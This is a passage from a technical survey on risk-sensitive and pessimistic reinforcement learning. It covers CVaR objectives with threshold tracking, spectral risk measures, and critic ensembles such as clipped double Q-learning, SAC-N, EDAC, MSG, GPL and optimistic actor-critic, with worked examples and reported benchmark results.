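The loss can be much larger than 0.54. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two steps, each offering a choice between a certain loss of 5 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the gamble at the last step has a CVaR of −10, so an agent following the usual rule takes the loss of 5. With that loss still to come, gambling at the first step has a CVaR of −15, so the agent takes the loss there too and ends with a certain −10. Gambling twice loses money in only one episode in a hundred. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 79 (the paper prints 7.9, apparently a misplaced decimal point), and its mean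 is 178.

### Keeping track of a threshold

The standard repair, which Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011, starts from the formula that gives CVaR as a maximum over a threshold, here called b. For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimise the expected shortfall below b, which is an ordinary average. It can do this with standard methods if it adds the threshold to its state and updates it after every reward:

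b ← (b − r)/γ

The updated b is the return the agent still needs to reach its original threshold. In the valley, if b is above 1, the agent falls short by b − 1 on the road. If b is at most 2, it falls short on the bridge only after a collapse, which has probability 0.05 and leaves it short by b + 10. The two expected shortfalls are equal at b = 1.5/0.95, or about 1.58. The agent takes the bridge if b is higher than that and the road if it is lower. In the coin example, the best starting threshold is 2. The agent therefore still needs 2 after a payment of 0 and takes the bridge, but needs only 1 after a payment of 1 and takes the road.

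An agent that is 10 or more above its threshold is indifferent between routes, because it stays above the threshold even if a bridge collapses under it. It may therefore cross a dangerous bridge even when it gains nothing by doing so, and its static CVaR does not change.

The agent also has to find the starting threshold b. For a fixed policy, the best b is the α-quantile of the return, so one can alternate between improving the policy for a given b and updating b for the new policy, but this can stop before reaching the best policy. If the agent in the coin example starts by always taking the road, the 0.4-quantile of its return is 1. With a threshold of 1, the road's return never falls below the threshold, so neither the policy nor the threshold changes, and the agent stays at a CVaR of 1 instead of reaching 1.25. Searching over all starting thresholds avoids this problem.

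Lim and Malik object that learning the enlarged problem directly takes a lot of data, since the agent may have to experience the same step under many different thresholds.

### One distribution for every threshold

Their own method keeps one return distribution per state and action and uses the threshold b only to choose actions. At the start, the agent takes the action with the highest CVaR and sets b to that action's α-quantile. It then updates b after every reward and takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall below b. Training uses the same rule to choose the next action in the target.

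With correct distributions, this solves the example with p = 0.3. The threshold starts at 1 and is still 1 after a first reward of 0. The expected shortfall below the threshold is 0.3 for the gamble and 0.99 for the certain reward of 0.01, so the agent gambles.

Lim and Malik prove that the optimal policy's distributions are a fixed point of their update, provided that the optimal static policy is unique, depends only on the current state, and remains optimal for every threshold the update can produce. They leave open whether learning converges to this fixed point, and the same example shows how it might not. Suppose the critic has learned the distributions that result from choosing 0.01. The 0.2-quantile at the start is then 0.01, and with that threshold the certain 0.01 has no shortfall while the gamble has one of 0.003. The agent therefore chooses 0.01 again, and its returns match the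 critic's estimate. Lim and Malik nevertheless observed convergence to the optimum on small problems, including some where the best policy depends on the past.

They tested the method on a three-step task where each step offers a choice between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The best policy that ignores past rewards takes the riskier reward at every step once α exceeds about 0.63. The usual rule takes the safer reward at the last step until α reaches about 0.83, because it doesn't account for how the earlier rewards would partly offset a bad last one. The new method had a higher CVaR at every level tested.

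In a more realistic test, agents had to decide when to exercise stock options on ten large American companies. Lim and Malik fitted a price simulator to data from 2005 to 2015, trained the agents in it, and tested them on real prices from 2016 to 2019. The new method again did better than the usual rule across a range of α values, with the largest gap at the low ones. The test used only ten episodes of 100 days for each stock, so it is weak evidence about rare losses.

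### Remembering the whole history

Zhou and colleagues' trajectory Q-learning gives the critic the history of states and actions and trains it to predict the return of the entire episode, including the part already earned. In their two-step example, an agent that has just gambled compares the CVaR of this total return for each action. It is 79 for gambling again and −15 for taking the loss, so the agent gambles again.

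They claim that the method converges to the best policy for a broad class of risk measures, and report better results than earlier methods on small grids and continuous control. Their analysis mainly covers environments where the next state is certain and only the reward is random. Comparing totals is useful there because the history contains no rewards, so the result of the first gamble still counts as unknown at the second step. In Lim and Malik's example, however, reaching the second state reveals that the first step gave no reward. Both totals then include a known 0, and an agent that picks the highest CVaR of the total still takes 0.01. Adding any known amount to every option leaves their order by CVaR unchanged, so the agent needs not only memory but also a threshold that it carries over from the start.

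### Static spectral risk

CVaR ignores all outcomes above its tail. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles of the return, with weights that never increase from the worst outcome to the best. Equivalently, it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For example, half the mean plus half the CVaR at 0.2 gives the bridge a value of 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.2.

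Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, optimise static measures of this kind with an algorithm called QR-SRM. It adds two numbers to the state, the discounted reward so far and the discount factor that applies to the next reward. In place of the threshold method's single b, it uses a concave function h of the total return, with bends at several quantiles. The algorithm alternates between learning the policy with the highest average of h, while h is fixed, and recalculating h from the return distribution at the start of the episode.

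With exact optimisation, each round gives a result at least as good as the last, but Moghimi and Ku do not prove that the algorithm reaches the best policy. The coin example shows why this would be hard to prove, since for CVaR the function h has just one bend and the alternation can get stuck in the same way. Searching over every bend would avoid this, but they consider it too computationally demanding.

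They tested QR-SRM in a simulated market where an asset's price tends to return to its average. The table compares it with the usual rule and with QR-DQN, which maximises the mean:

| Agent | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 1.40 | −0.24 | −1.76 |
| Usual rule, α = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
| QR-SRM, α = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.27 | −0.44 |
| Usual rule, α = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
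| QR-SRM, α = 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| QR-SRM, half mean and half CVaR at 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.26 | −0.68 |

At α = 0.5, QR-SRM achieved almost twice the usual rule's CVaR. At α = 0.2, the usual rule had a slightly higher CVaR but a lower mean, and the difference in CVaR was about the size of the spread between training runs. The mixed measure kept most of QR-DQN's mean and removed more than half of its tail loss.

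The results were less clear in a simulated moon landing with wind. The mixed measure had the best CVaR at level 0.2, scoring −2.85 compared with −24.79 for QR-DQN, but the standard deviation across runs was above 20 for both.

### Splitting the risk level does not work

Instead of a reward threshold, an agent could keep track of its risk level. In a worked example by Moghimi and Ku, a CVaR at level 0.4 at the start becomes a CVaR at 0.5 in one of the next states and at 0.25 in the other. For a fixed policy, the general formula is

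CVaR_α(R) = min over q of Σ_s q_s CVaR_{α q_s/p_s}(R | s)

where p_s is the true probability of reaching state s and q is a reweighted distribution in which no probability exceeds p_s/α. Chow and colleagues turned this into a planning method in 2015 by letting the agent choose the best action for each state and risk level. Several later papers adopted it. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to handle than a running total of rewards.

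*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the planning method can give the wrong answer. In its counterexample, α is 0.5 and the episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. State 2 always pays 10. In state 1 the agent can take a certain 0 or a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. If it takes the 0, the worst half of episodes pays 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of a 0.2 probability of −50 and a 0.3 probability of 10, so the CVaR is −14. The true optimum is therefore 0, but the planning method returns 4.

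The error comes from the order of the choices. CVaR corresponds to an adversary who picks the worst q after seeing the agent's policy, but the planning method lets the agent pick its action after seeing q. The agent then chooses the certain 0 if the adversary puts little weight on state 1, and the gamble if it puts a lot of weight there. The adversary does best with a weight of 0.6, where both actions in state 1 are worth 0 and the total is 0.4 × 10 = 4. A planner that breaks this tie by choosing the gamble reports 4 but gets −14.

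A finer grid of risk levels does not remove the error. Hau and colleagues note that the error also affects applications built on the method, including motion planning for automated vehicles. Their result does not affect the formula for evaluating a fixed policy or threshold methods. A similar planning method for value at risk is correct because the agent maximises over both the actions and the division of the risk level, and the order of two maximisations does not matter.

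### What dynamic programming can optimise

Dynamic programming builds a plan for the whole episode out of the best choices at later steps. Few utilities allow this without extra memory, as Sladky's result in the discussion of exponential utility showed. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) builds on conditions that Pires and colleagues set out in 2025 for agents that carry a running total of past rewards.

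The central condition is that if an objective ranks one distribution at least as high as another in every branch of a coin flip, it must also rank the mixture of the branches at least as high. The expected utility of the total return satisfies this condition for any utility function, but CVaR does not. In the earlier coin example, switching from the bridge to the road after a payment of 0 raises the CVaR in that branch from 0.5 to 1 and leaves the other branch unchanged, yet it lowers the CVaR of the whole episode from 1.25 to 1. Dynamic programming can therefore minimise the shortfall exactly for a given threshold, but the threshold has to be chosen outside it.

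Discounting adds a second condition, that multiplying all outcomes by γ must not change their ranking. A shortfall below zero meets this condition, but exponential utility does not, so the discounted entropic agent had to track how many steps had passed.

Moghimi and colleagues drop this second condition by making the policy depend on time as well as on the running total. For episodes of known length, their method covers any non-increasing discount and all optimised certainty equivalents, which include CVaR and the entropic measure. They find the threshold by searching a grid, which introduces an error of at most (1 + L)δ/2, where δ is the grid spacing and L is the steepest slope of the utility. For CVaR at 0.1, L is 10, so with a spacing of 0.1 the error is at most 0.55.

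A small example in the paper shows that the same change in discounting can make one agent less patient and another more patient, depending on their attitudes to risk. An agent on a grid can head for one of six targets at different distances. With a discount of 0.8 per step, an agent that maximises the mean picks the second-nearest target, which gives a reward of 70 or 0 with equal probability. A strongly risk-averse entropic agent picks the fourth-nearest, which always gives a reward of 20. Moghimi and colleagues then replace the discount with a hyperbolic one, 1/(1 + t), which falls quickly at first and slowly later. The mean-maximising agent now prefers the nearest target, and the risk-averse agent prefers the farthest.

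They also trained agents with hyperbolic discounting on 50 Atari games. In 39 of them, the version that kept to one objective from the start of the episode beat a version that restarted its discounting at every step. The median improvement was 18 per cent. This result supports consistent discounting, but the experiment did not test risk aversion.

### The case for the simple rule

Despite these failures, the usual rule has practical advantages. It needs no extra input to the critic, no search for a threshold and no additional training data. In the trading experiment, it cut the average loss in the worst fifth of episodes from 1.76 to 0.17. The static method did about as well.

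Static CVaR is also not always what a designer wants. In the coin example, the best static plan causes a collapse in one episode out of 40, while the usual rule always takes the road and never causes one. An agent that follows a static objective takes more risk when it is behind its threshold, and may give no weight to a collapse when it is far enough ahead. That may suit an investor who cares only about year-end wealth. For a delivery robot, a collision is just as harmful after a good morning as after a bad one, so a rule based only on future rewards may be better.

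The rule does not reliably reduce tail losses. On the Atari game Asterix, Lim and Malik trained agents for 30 million steps with α = 0.25 and three random seeds. The rule led to a lower mean and a lower CVaR than training that ignored risk, while their threshold method had the best CVaR. They caution that longer training might change the order. A designer who uses the rule therefore cannot infer the risk of a whole episode from the critic's CVaR at each step, and has to measure it on complete test episodes.

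## Ensembles of critics as conservative estimates

The rules discussed so far rank actions by a number derived from the critic's estimates, which can be wrong. Even if the errors average zero, they lead to overestimation when the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose two actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The higher estimate is then too high by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. With ten equally good actions, the average excess is about 1.54σ.

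Q-learning propagates this overestimation because its target takes a maximum over the next actions. If every state offers two equally good actions, the errors have σ = 1, and γ is 0.99, the overestimation adds up to about 56 over a long episode.

In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) prove under mild assumptions that actor-critic methods also overestimate values, even though they do not take an explicit maximum. The actor also shifts towards actions that the critic mistakenly scores highly. To measure the overestimation, Fujimoto et al. trained DDPG on two simulated robots, one walking and one hopping, and compared its average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average return over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were clearly too high.

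### The minimum of several critics

An older remedy, double Q-learning, uses one critic to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, the second critic is no more likely to overestimate the chosen action than any other. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the usual deep version, in which a delayed copy of the critic evaluates the action, hardly helped in actor-critic methods because the policy changes so slowly that the critic and its copy are nearly the same. Two separately trained critics worked better, but they still learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates, so their errors were not independent.

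Fujimoto and colleagues therefore take the lower of the two estimates as the value of the next state:

y = r + γ min{ Q₁(s′, π(s′)), Q₂(s′, π(s′)) }

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" introduced clipped double Q-learning, which uses the minimum of two critics' estimates to compute the learning target, and built it into the algorithm TD3. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method that also rewards the actor for acting randomly, uses the same minimum.

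If the errors of N critics are independent and normal, taking the minimum of their estimates lowers the estimate for a single action by an average amount that grows slowly with N. The last column of the table shows the average error that remains when the agent then picks whichever of two equally good actions has the higher estimate.

| Critics | Average shift for one action | Average error after choosing between two |
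|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.56σ |
| 2 | −0.56σ | −0.10σ |
| 5 | −1.16σ | −0.79σ |
| 10 | −1.54σ | −1.21σ |

Two critics almost cancel the overestimation in this example, while ten replace it with a larger underestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far less harmful, because the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so does not spread their errors to other states. Underestimation is still a problem for exploration, because an agent that avoids a good action never finds out that its estimate was too low.

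Clipped double Q-learning takes the minimum of two critics' estimates, which equals their mean minus half the distance between them. It is therefore one case of a broader rule that subtracts some multiple of the critics' disagreement from their mean. Subtracting k standard deviations directly lets a designer set the degree of pessimism independently of the number of critics, whereas taking the minimum requires roughly 500 critics to reach k = 3.

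REDQ, a method from 2021, separates the two in another way. As Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Multi-Actor Multi-Critic Deep Deterministic Reinforcement Learning with a Novel Q-Ensemble Method*, it keeps a pool of critics, draws two at random and uses their minimum as the target. The average shift stays at −0.56σ however large the pool is. REDQ also makes 20 updates for every step in the environment, so it needs less experience to learn. Wu and colleagues' own method uses a fixed quantile of the pool instead of the random pair and trains several actors, but it did not significantly outperform a version of REDQ on any of five simulated robots.

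Truncated quantile critics discard the highest quantiles from a group of distributional critics. This penalises disagreement between the critics, but it adds a little risk aversion even when they agree perfectly. If every critic has learned the bridge's true distribution, discarding the highest tenth of the quantiles lowers the mean from 1.4 to 1.33, which is the bridge's CVaR at level 0.9.

### Caution that disappears with data

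A penalty on disagreement alone does not make an agent risk-averse in any lasting way. Suppose the bridge agent values each route at its average return so far minus one standard error, the typical distance between a sample average and the true mean. The bridge's return has a standard deviation of √6.84, or 2.6, so after n crossings with an average near 1.4 the agent values the bridge at

1.4 − 2.6/√n

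The penalised estimate for the bridge stays below 1, the value of the road, until about 43 crossings, after which the agent prefers the bridge. If the penalty is two standard errors, the agent switches after 171 crossings. As the number of crossings n grows, the penalty shrinks to zero, and the agent acts like one that maximises the mean.

A critic ensemble can approximate this calculation badly. Critics that start from different weights but train on the same crossings all move towards the same sample average. The spread of their estimates for the bridge can therefore vanish long before the 43rd crossing, even if that average is still far from the true value. Training each critic on its own random resample of the crossings brings the spread closer to the standard error. But until the first collapse, every resample contains only returns of 2, so all the critics converge to 2.

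Critics can also keep disagreeing after they have seen plenty of data. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of the bridge's value keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.6, because each collapse pulls it down sharply. If each critic learns from different crossings, the minimum of their estimates will stay somewhat below 1.4 forever. This residual risk aversion depends on the learning rate, so a designer cannot rely on it as a safety setting.

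### Learning from a fixed dataset

Ensemble pessimism matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try out actions. An online agent that overestimates an action will eventually take it and discover the mistake, but an offline agent gets no such correction, and the error spreads through the targets to other states.

Suppose the records for the valley contain thousands of trips by road and bridge but none by ferry. Four critics agree on the values of the road and the bridge but value the ferry at 5, 3, 1 and −1. An agent that uses their average, 2, takes the ferry despite having no data on it, while an agent that uses their minimum, −1, takes the bridge.

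Many offline methods instead keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or lower the values of all unrecorded actions, as conservative Q-learning (CQL) does. An, Moon and colleagues (2021) object in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* that this also rules out unrecorded actions whose values the critics can predict with confidence. Their method, SAC-N, increases the number of critics in SAC from 2 to N and uses the critics' lowest estimate both in the critic target and in the score the actor maximises.

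They tested it on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, using records of mediocre behaviour by two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. With enough critics, SAC-N clearly outperformed CQL. In a run with ten critics on the HalfCheetah data, they also measured the penalty, which is the critics' mean minus their minimum. Throughout training, it was much larger for random actions than for recorded ones, as intended. This gap widened as they added critics.

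On the Hopper data, however, SAC-N needed 500 critics to learn stably. An and colleagues traced this to critics whose estimates change in similar ways when the action changes. All the critics are fitted to the recorded action, so their estimates roughly agree there. When the action changes slightly, each critic's estimate changes by the size of that change times the critic's slope in that direction. If the slopes are equal, the estimates also agree for the new action, even though there is no data on it.

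Suppose two critics evaluate the actions of a robot with two joints. The first critic's estimate rises by 0.8 per unit of movement in the first joint and by 0.6 per unit in the second. The second critic's slopes are 0.8 and −0.6. If the actor moves the second joint by 0.5, the estimates change by +0.3 and −0.3, and the minimum falls. If it moves the first joint by 0.5, both estimates rise by 0.4 and the ensemble applies no penalty, so the actor can drift away from the data along that joint.

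An and colleagues' second method, EDAC, adds a term to the critics' training that discourages parallel slopes at the recorded actions. It scales each critic's slopes to a vector of length one. The total variance of these vectors is then 1 minus the squared length of their average, so making the average shorter spreads them out. In the example, the average is (0.8, 0), so the total variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. EDAC needed about a tenth as many critics as SAC-N and had the best results on most of the D4RL tasks tested.

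### Shared and independent targets

SAC-N trains all its critics towards one pessimistic target. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue that this common design is flawed, because it can turn the intended penalty into a bonus. They compare two ways of computing the target. With shared targets, every critic learns from the same lower bound:

y = r + γ [ mean_j Q_j(s′, π(s′)) − sd_j Q_j(s′, π(s′)) ]

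where mean_j and sd_j are the mean and standard deviation over the critics. With independent targets, critic i learns only from its own estimate:

y_i = r + γ Q_i(s′, π(s′))

In both cases, the agent's final estimate is the critics' mean minus their standard deviation. With independent targets, this subtraction is the only source of pessimism.

To compare the two, Ghasemipour and colleagues analyse infinitely wide neural networks that differ only in their initial weights and evaluate a fixed policy on a fixed dataset. In this setting, the effect of training has an exact formula. Let C be a matrix of how strongly each next-state value responds to each target in the data. Let u_i be the part of critic i's initial error that one round of fitting leaves in place, and let R be the recorded rewards. Repeated updates carry values and errors along through the matrix B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, and the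 final estimates approach

independent targets: BCR − √E[(B u_i)²]

shared targets: BCR − B √E[u_i²]

where the averages run over critics and the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. The first term is what the critics would learn without pessimism. With independent targets, the penalty is the root of an average square, which cannot be negative. With shared targets, the matrix B multiplies the standard deviations after the root. Entries of B can be negative, because raising a network's output at one point may lower it at another, as with a seesaw. The penalty can then be negative too.

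Pessimism with shared targets can raise an estimate, as an example with two estimates shows. Suppose the leftover errors have standard deviations of 1 for the first estimate and 2 for the second, and the first estimate falls by 0.8 whenever the second rises by 1. Shared targets lower the second estimate by 2, which raises the first by 1.6. After subtracting its own penalty of 1, the first estimate is still 0.6 higher than it would be without pessimism. With independent targets and independent errors, the first estimate's standard deviation is √(1² + 0.8² × 2²), or about 1.89, and the agent subtracts all of it.

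Ghasemipour and colleagues then checked how easily this happens. They ran 1,000 simulations with linear critics, 30-dimensional states and actions, γ = 0.5 and datasets of five episodes with five steps each. After removing runs in which the updates might diverge, they found 221 that gave a bonus to at least one next state-action pair in the data. They do not report how many runs remained, so the share of affected runs is unknown. A bonus at one point out of 25 might not change what an agent does.

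MSG trains its critics on independent targets and trains the actor on the mean of their estimates minus 4 or 8 standard deviations, which is more pessimistic than the minimum of 500 critics. It can also add a CQL-style term that lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to those of the recorded actions. In experiments, this term was useful when the data covered only a narrow range of behaviour or when small deviations could make a robot fall.

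The clearest results come from a simulated four-legged robot that must cross a maze using records of aimless walks. It receives a reward only at the goal, so the agent has to piece together a route from parts of different records. The table gives scores on two datasets for each maze size, along with published scores for CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), the best earlier method:

| Maze and dataset | MSG, 64 critics | MSG, 4 critics | IQL | CQL |
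|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 89.6 | 83.0 | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 88.6 | 83.0 | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| Large, play | 72.6 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 15.8 |
| Large, diverse | 71.4 | 58.2 | 47.5 | 14.9 |

The MSG scores are for the best of eight settings on each task, so they partly reflect tuning. The comparison with shared targets is more informative. When Ghasemipour and colleagues changed two lines of code to use a shared lower bound or a shared minimum as the target, the agents failed completely on these mazes with both 4 and 64 critics.

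Results on the simpler D4RL robots are less consistent. With four critics, a shared lower bound did worse than a single critic. The paper's main text and appendix give conflicting results for the shared minimum with four critics, with one placing it on a par with MSG and the other well below. With 64 critics, the shared minimum got worse in 7 of 12 settings, which is hard to reconcile with An and colleagues' finding that more critics helped SAC-N. On RL Unplugged, another offline benchmark, MSG matched or beat the best earlier methods on all tasks except a running humanoid, using networks about one sixtieth the size.

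The theory may also describe practical networks only loosely. In a small example with a gap in the data, independent targets correctly produced high uncertainty at states from which the policy would later pass through the gap, but shared targets also gave a reasonable lower bound. When Ghasemipour and colleagues widened the networks to approach the theorem's setting, the critics' disagreement almost vanished. The theorem shows that shared targets can fail, and they sometimes did in the mazes, but neither result establishes how often this happens.

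Researchers still use shared targets. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SAC-N's minimum as a way to stop overestimated values from spreading. Wu and colleagues also train all their critics towards a common estimate, though their agents learn online, where new experience can correct an unintended bonus.

### Errors that critics have in common

An ensemble can detect only the errors on which its members differ. If the errors of ten critics have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, taking the minimum lowers the estimate by 0.49σ on average instead of 1.54σ, which is less than with two independent critics. Most of the error is then common to all ten, and adding critics does little to reduce it because they are trained on the same data with the same kind of network.

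Separate networks also slow training. In the experiments by Ghasemipour and colleagues, MSG with 4 networks trained at 64 per cent of the speed of a single network, and MSG with 64 networks at 11 per cent. Giving 64 critics a common network with separate final layers raised the speed to 88 per cent. On the mazes, however, this and two other designs meant to reduce computation failed with most settings. Such designs had worked well for estimating uncertainty in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples and its predictions don't affect its targets.

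### Learning how pessimistic to be

The right amount of pessimism depends on the size of the critics' errors, which changes during training. Cetin and Celiktutan (2023), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, measured the bias of two simple variants of SAC over ten runs. The bias varied between tasks and training stages, and even between runs that differed only in random seed. They conclude that no fixed penalty can be right throughout.

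Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP), a 2021 method, treats choosing a degree of optimism or pessimism as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and favours those that have earned higher rewards. In TOP, the reward depends on the agent's recent returns.

Cetin and Celiktutan's method, GPL, adjusts the penalty according to the estimated bias instead. It subtracts β times the average distance between pairs of critics, so two critics with β = 0.5 give clipped double Q-learning. To estimate the bias, GPL compares the target, which uses the current policy's next action, with the critics' value for the recorded action. Training the actor selects for critic errors in the target but not in the recorded action's value. GPL raises β if the targets are higher on average and reduces it if they are lower.

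On a simulated humanoid, SAC with GPL reached a score of 5,000 within 100,000 steps, more than nine times as fast as ordinary SAC and 2.5 times as fast as REDQ. On 12 tasks in which the agent saw only camera images, GPL raised the average score of a strong existing method from 545 to 620 after 1.5 million frames. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that GPL assumes accurate values for recorded actions, an assumption that may not hold for neural networks.

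*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns two coefficients, one for the critics' shared target and one for the actor. Each multiplies the average distance between pairs of critics, and a negative value means pessimism. If the target is more often above the current estimate than below it in a batch of data, the algorithm lowers the target's coefficient by a fixed amount, and otherwise raises it. The actor's coefficient moves the opposite way. In the experiments, the target soon became pessimistic while the actor stayed neutral or slightly optimistic. The paper reports that the method beat REDQ on most of 14 robot tasks.

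Their convergence proof covers much less pessimism than this suggests, because it requires the target's coefficient to stay within a range that shrinks as γ approaches 1. With ten critics and γ = 0.99, that range is about −0.009 to 0.009, whereas clipped double Q-learning corresponds to a coefficient of −0.5.

GPL and the method of Werge and colleagues both calibrate the critics against targets that the critics help produce. If the data contain only safe bridge crossings, every target and every estimate is 2, so neither method corrects anything. Even when GPL works perfectly, it brings the average bias to zero rather than giving a lower bound on the value of each action, so it can make an agent learn faster without making it more careful.

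### One critic with a penalty for randomness

Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, questions whether controlling overestimation requires an ensemble at all. He argues that an agent should explore actions with high epistemic uncertainty, so a penalty on that uncertainty works against learning. His algorithm, STAC, trains a single critic to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the target, and subtracts a multiple of σ:

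y = r + γ [ μ(s′, a′) − βσ(s′, a′) ]

SAC's bonus for random behaviour is left out here. The actor also maximises μ − βσ. This critic's σ covers the randomness of one step, including shifts in the target as the policy changes, because Özalp sees these fluctuations as the source of overestimation. The distributional critics described earlier instead learn the spread of the whole return.

STAC was compared with SAC and with DSAC, a distributional version of SAC, on nine tasks with five runs each. SAC and DSAC each used two critics. STAC had the highest final score on four tasks, including a two-legged robot on rough ground, where it scored 160 against 57 for DSAC and −51 for SAC. On the other five, at least one of the other methods scored higher. A more direct test replaced STAC's penalty with the minimum of two otherwise similar critics, and STAC scored higher than this variant on eight of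 the nine tasks.

But the comparison favours STAC, because Özalp chose β and whether to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, separately for each task according to the final score. SAC and DSAC had no dropout. The best β also varied widely between tasks. On Hopper, raising it from 0 to 0.5 tripled the score, while on a simulated moon landing the same change lowered the score from 266 to −78. The results show that one critic can be enough to control overestimation on these tasks, but only if the penalty suits the task.

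STAC's penalty also does not disappear with more data. On the bridge, μ converges to 1.4 and σ to 2.6, so the agent takes the road whenever β exceeds about 0.15, however many crossings it has seen. At β = 0.25, its value for the bridge converges to the one that the agent with the standard-error penalty assigns after 16 crossings. In a navigation task with a danger zone between the start and the goal, Özalp found that agents with a higher β tended to go around the zone while those with a lower β went through it, though he trained only one agent for each value of β.

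## How caution changes exploration

In the earlier example, an agent that lowers its estimate of the bridge by one standard error prefers the road until it has crossed the bridge about 43 times. If the agent chooses its own route, it may never cross it that often. While its estimate for the bridge is below its estimate for the road, it takes the road and collects no new data about the bridge, so its estimate for the bridge stays the same.

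An agent that overestimates an action soon takes it and discovers the mistake, but an underestimate can last indefinitely. The result is underexploration.

Bad luck can cause underexploration even without a penalty. Suppose an agent values the road at its true return of 1 and the bridge at its average return so far, and always takes the route with the higher value. A collapse in the first 11 crossings, which has probability 0.43, pulls the bridge's average below 1. From then on the agent takes the road, although the bridge has the higher mean return.

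A designer who wants to avoid collapses may not mind this mistake, but the same loop also keeps the agent from discovering safe routes. Suppose a ferry always pays 2, the agent has never taken it, and two critics value it at 3 and −1. An agent that uses the minimum, −1, takes the road. An agent that used the maximum would try the ferry, and after enough trips both critics would value it at 2.

### Exploring with an upper bound

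Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, identified two faults in how SAC and TD3 explore. They called the first pessimistic underexploration. SAC trains its actor to maximise the minimum of two critics, which serves as a lower bound on the true value. The policy is a bell curve over actions, and training adjusts its mean and width. If the lower bound peaks at the wrong action, the mean moves there and the curve narrows, because actions on either side score lower. The agent then rarely tries the distant actions that would expose the false peak. SAC's bonus for random behaviour keeps the width above zero, but does not make the agent search more widely around a false peak.

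As evidence, Ciosek and colleagues plotted the critics' lower bound and the policy in six random states from SAC's training on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They point to the pattern in one of the six states. This shows that the pattern occurs, but not how often.

The second fault is that actions drawn from a bell curve fall equally often on either side of its mean. Training changes the policy in small steps, so recent policies have already covered the actions on the side it has moved away from, and the critics learn little from more samples there.

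Their remedy, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), uses two policies. It trains a target policy on a lower bound, much as SAC does, but collects data with a separate exploration policy. This second policy follows an upper bound, the critics' mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation:

U(s, a) = mean_j Q_j(s, a) + β sd_j Q_j(s, a)

With two critics, β = 1 gives their maximum and β = −1 their minimum. At each step, OAC computes the gradient g of U at the target policy's mean action μ_T, and shifts the mean to

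μ_E = μ_T + √(2δ) Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

Here Σ is the covariance of both the target and exploration policies, and δ caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. For a one-dimensional action, the formula shifts the mean by √(2δ) standard deviations in the direction that increases U. With √(2δ) = 2, a policy with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1 explores around 0.4 if U increases with the action and around 0 if U decreases. The shift moves the agent away from a false peak and concentrates its samples on one side of the target policy's mean.

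The upper bound affects only which data the agent collects. The critics and the target policy still learn from lower bounds, so the optimism does not enter the training targets. OAC leaves those targets pessimistic, whereas adaptive methods such as GPL change how pessimistic they are. The best setting found by tuning on four simulated robots used both more caution and more optimism than the minimum and maximum provide. It trained the actor on the mean minus 3.65 standard deviations and explored with the mean plus 4.66 standard deviations.

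The same tuning set √(2δ) to 6.86, which lets the means of the exploration and target policies be up to 6.86 standard deviations apart. Two bell curves that far apart hardly overlap, so this cap on the divergence offers little protection to a real robot, although Ciosek and colleagues argue that it keeps the exploration policy near the target policy and makes catastrophically bad actions less likely.

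OAC's clearest gain was on a simulated humanoid, the hardest task and one that Ciosek and colleagues had not used for tuning. With four training updates per step, OAC scored 5,033 ± 147 and SAC scored 4,586 ± 117 (90 per cent confidence intervals), although the two runs used slightly different rates for updating the target networks. On the other four robots, OAC ranged from no better than SAC to somewhat better, and results on one of them were too variable to compare. When the researchers kept the shift but replaced the upper bound with the lower one, the humanoid's score fell and the other robots' scores changed little or not at all, so the benefit of optimism showed mainly on the humanoid.

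### Small actors and poor data

A trained agent needs only its actor, so a small actor lets a robot run faster and with less computation. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) cut SAC's actor to 32, 5 and 1 per cent of its usual number of weights and left the critics at full size. On simulated control tasks, agents with smaller actors earned lower returns and varied their actions less, and their critics gave lower values.

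To test whether the data caused the problem, Mastikhina and colleagues trained a full-sized actor on data collected by smaller actors. The smaller the collecting actor was, the worse the full-sized one performed. In the reverse test, the smallest actor generally improved as more of its data came from a full-sized actor, though on some tasks it did worse when all of its data did.

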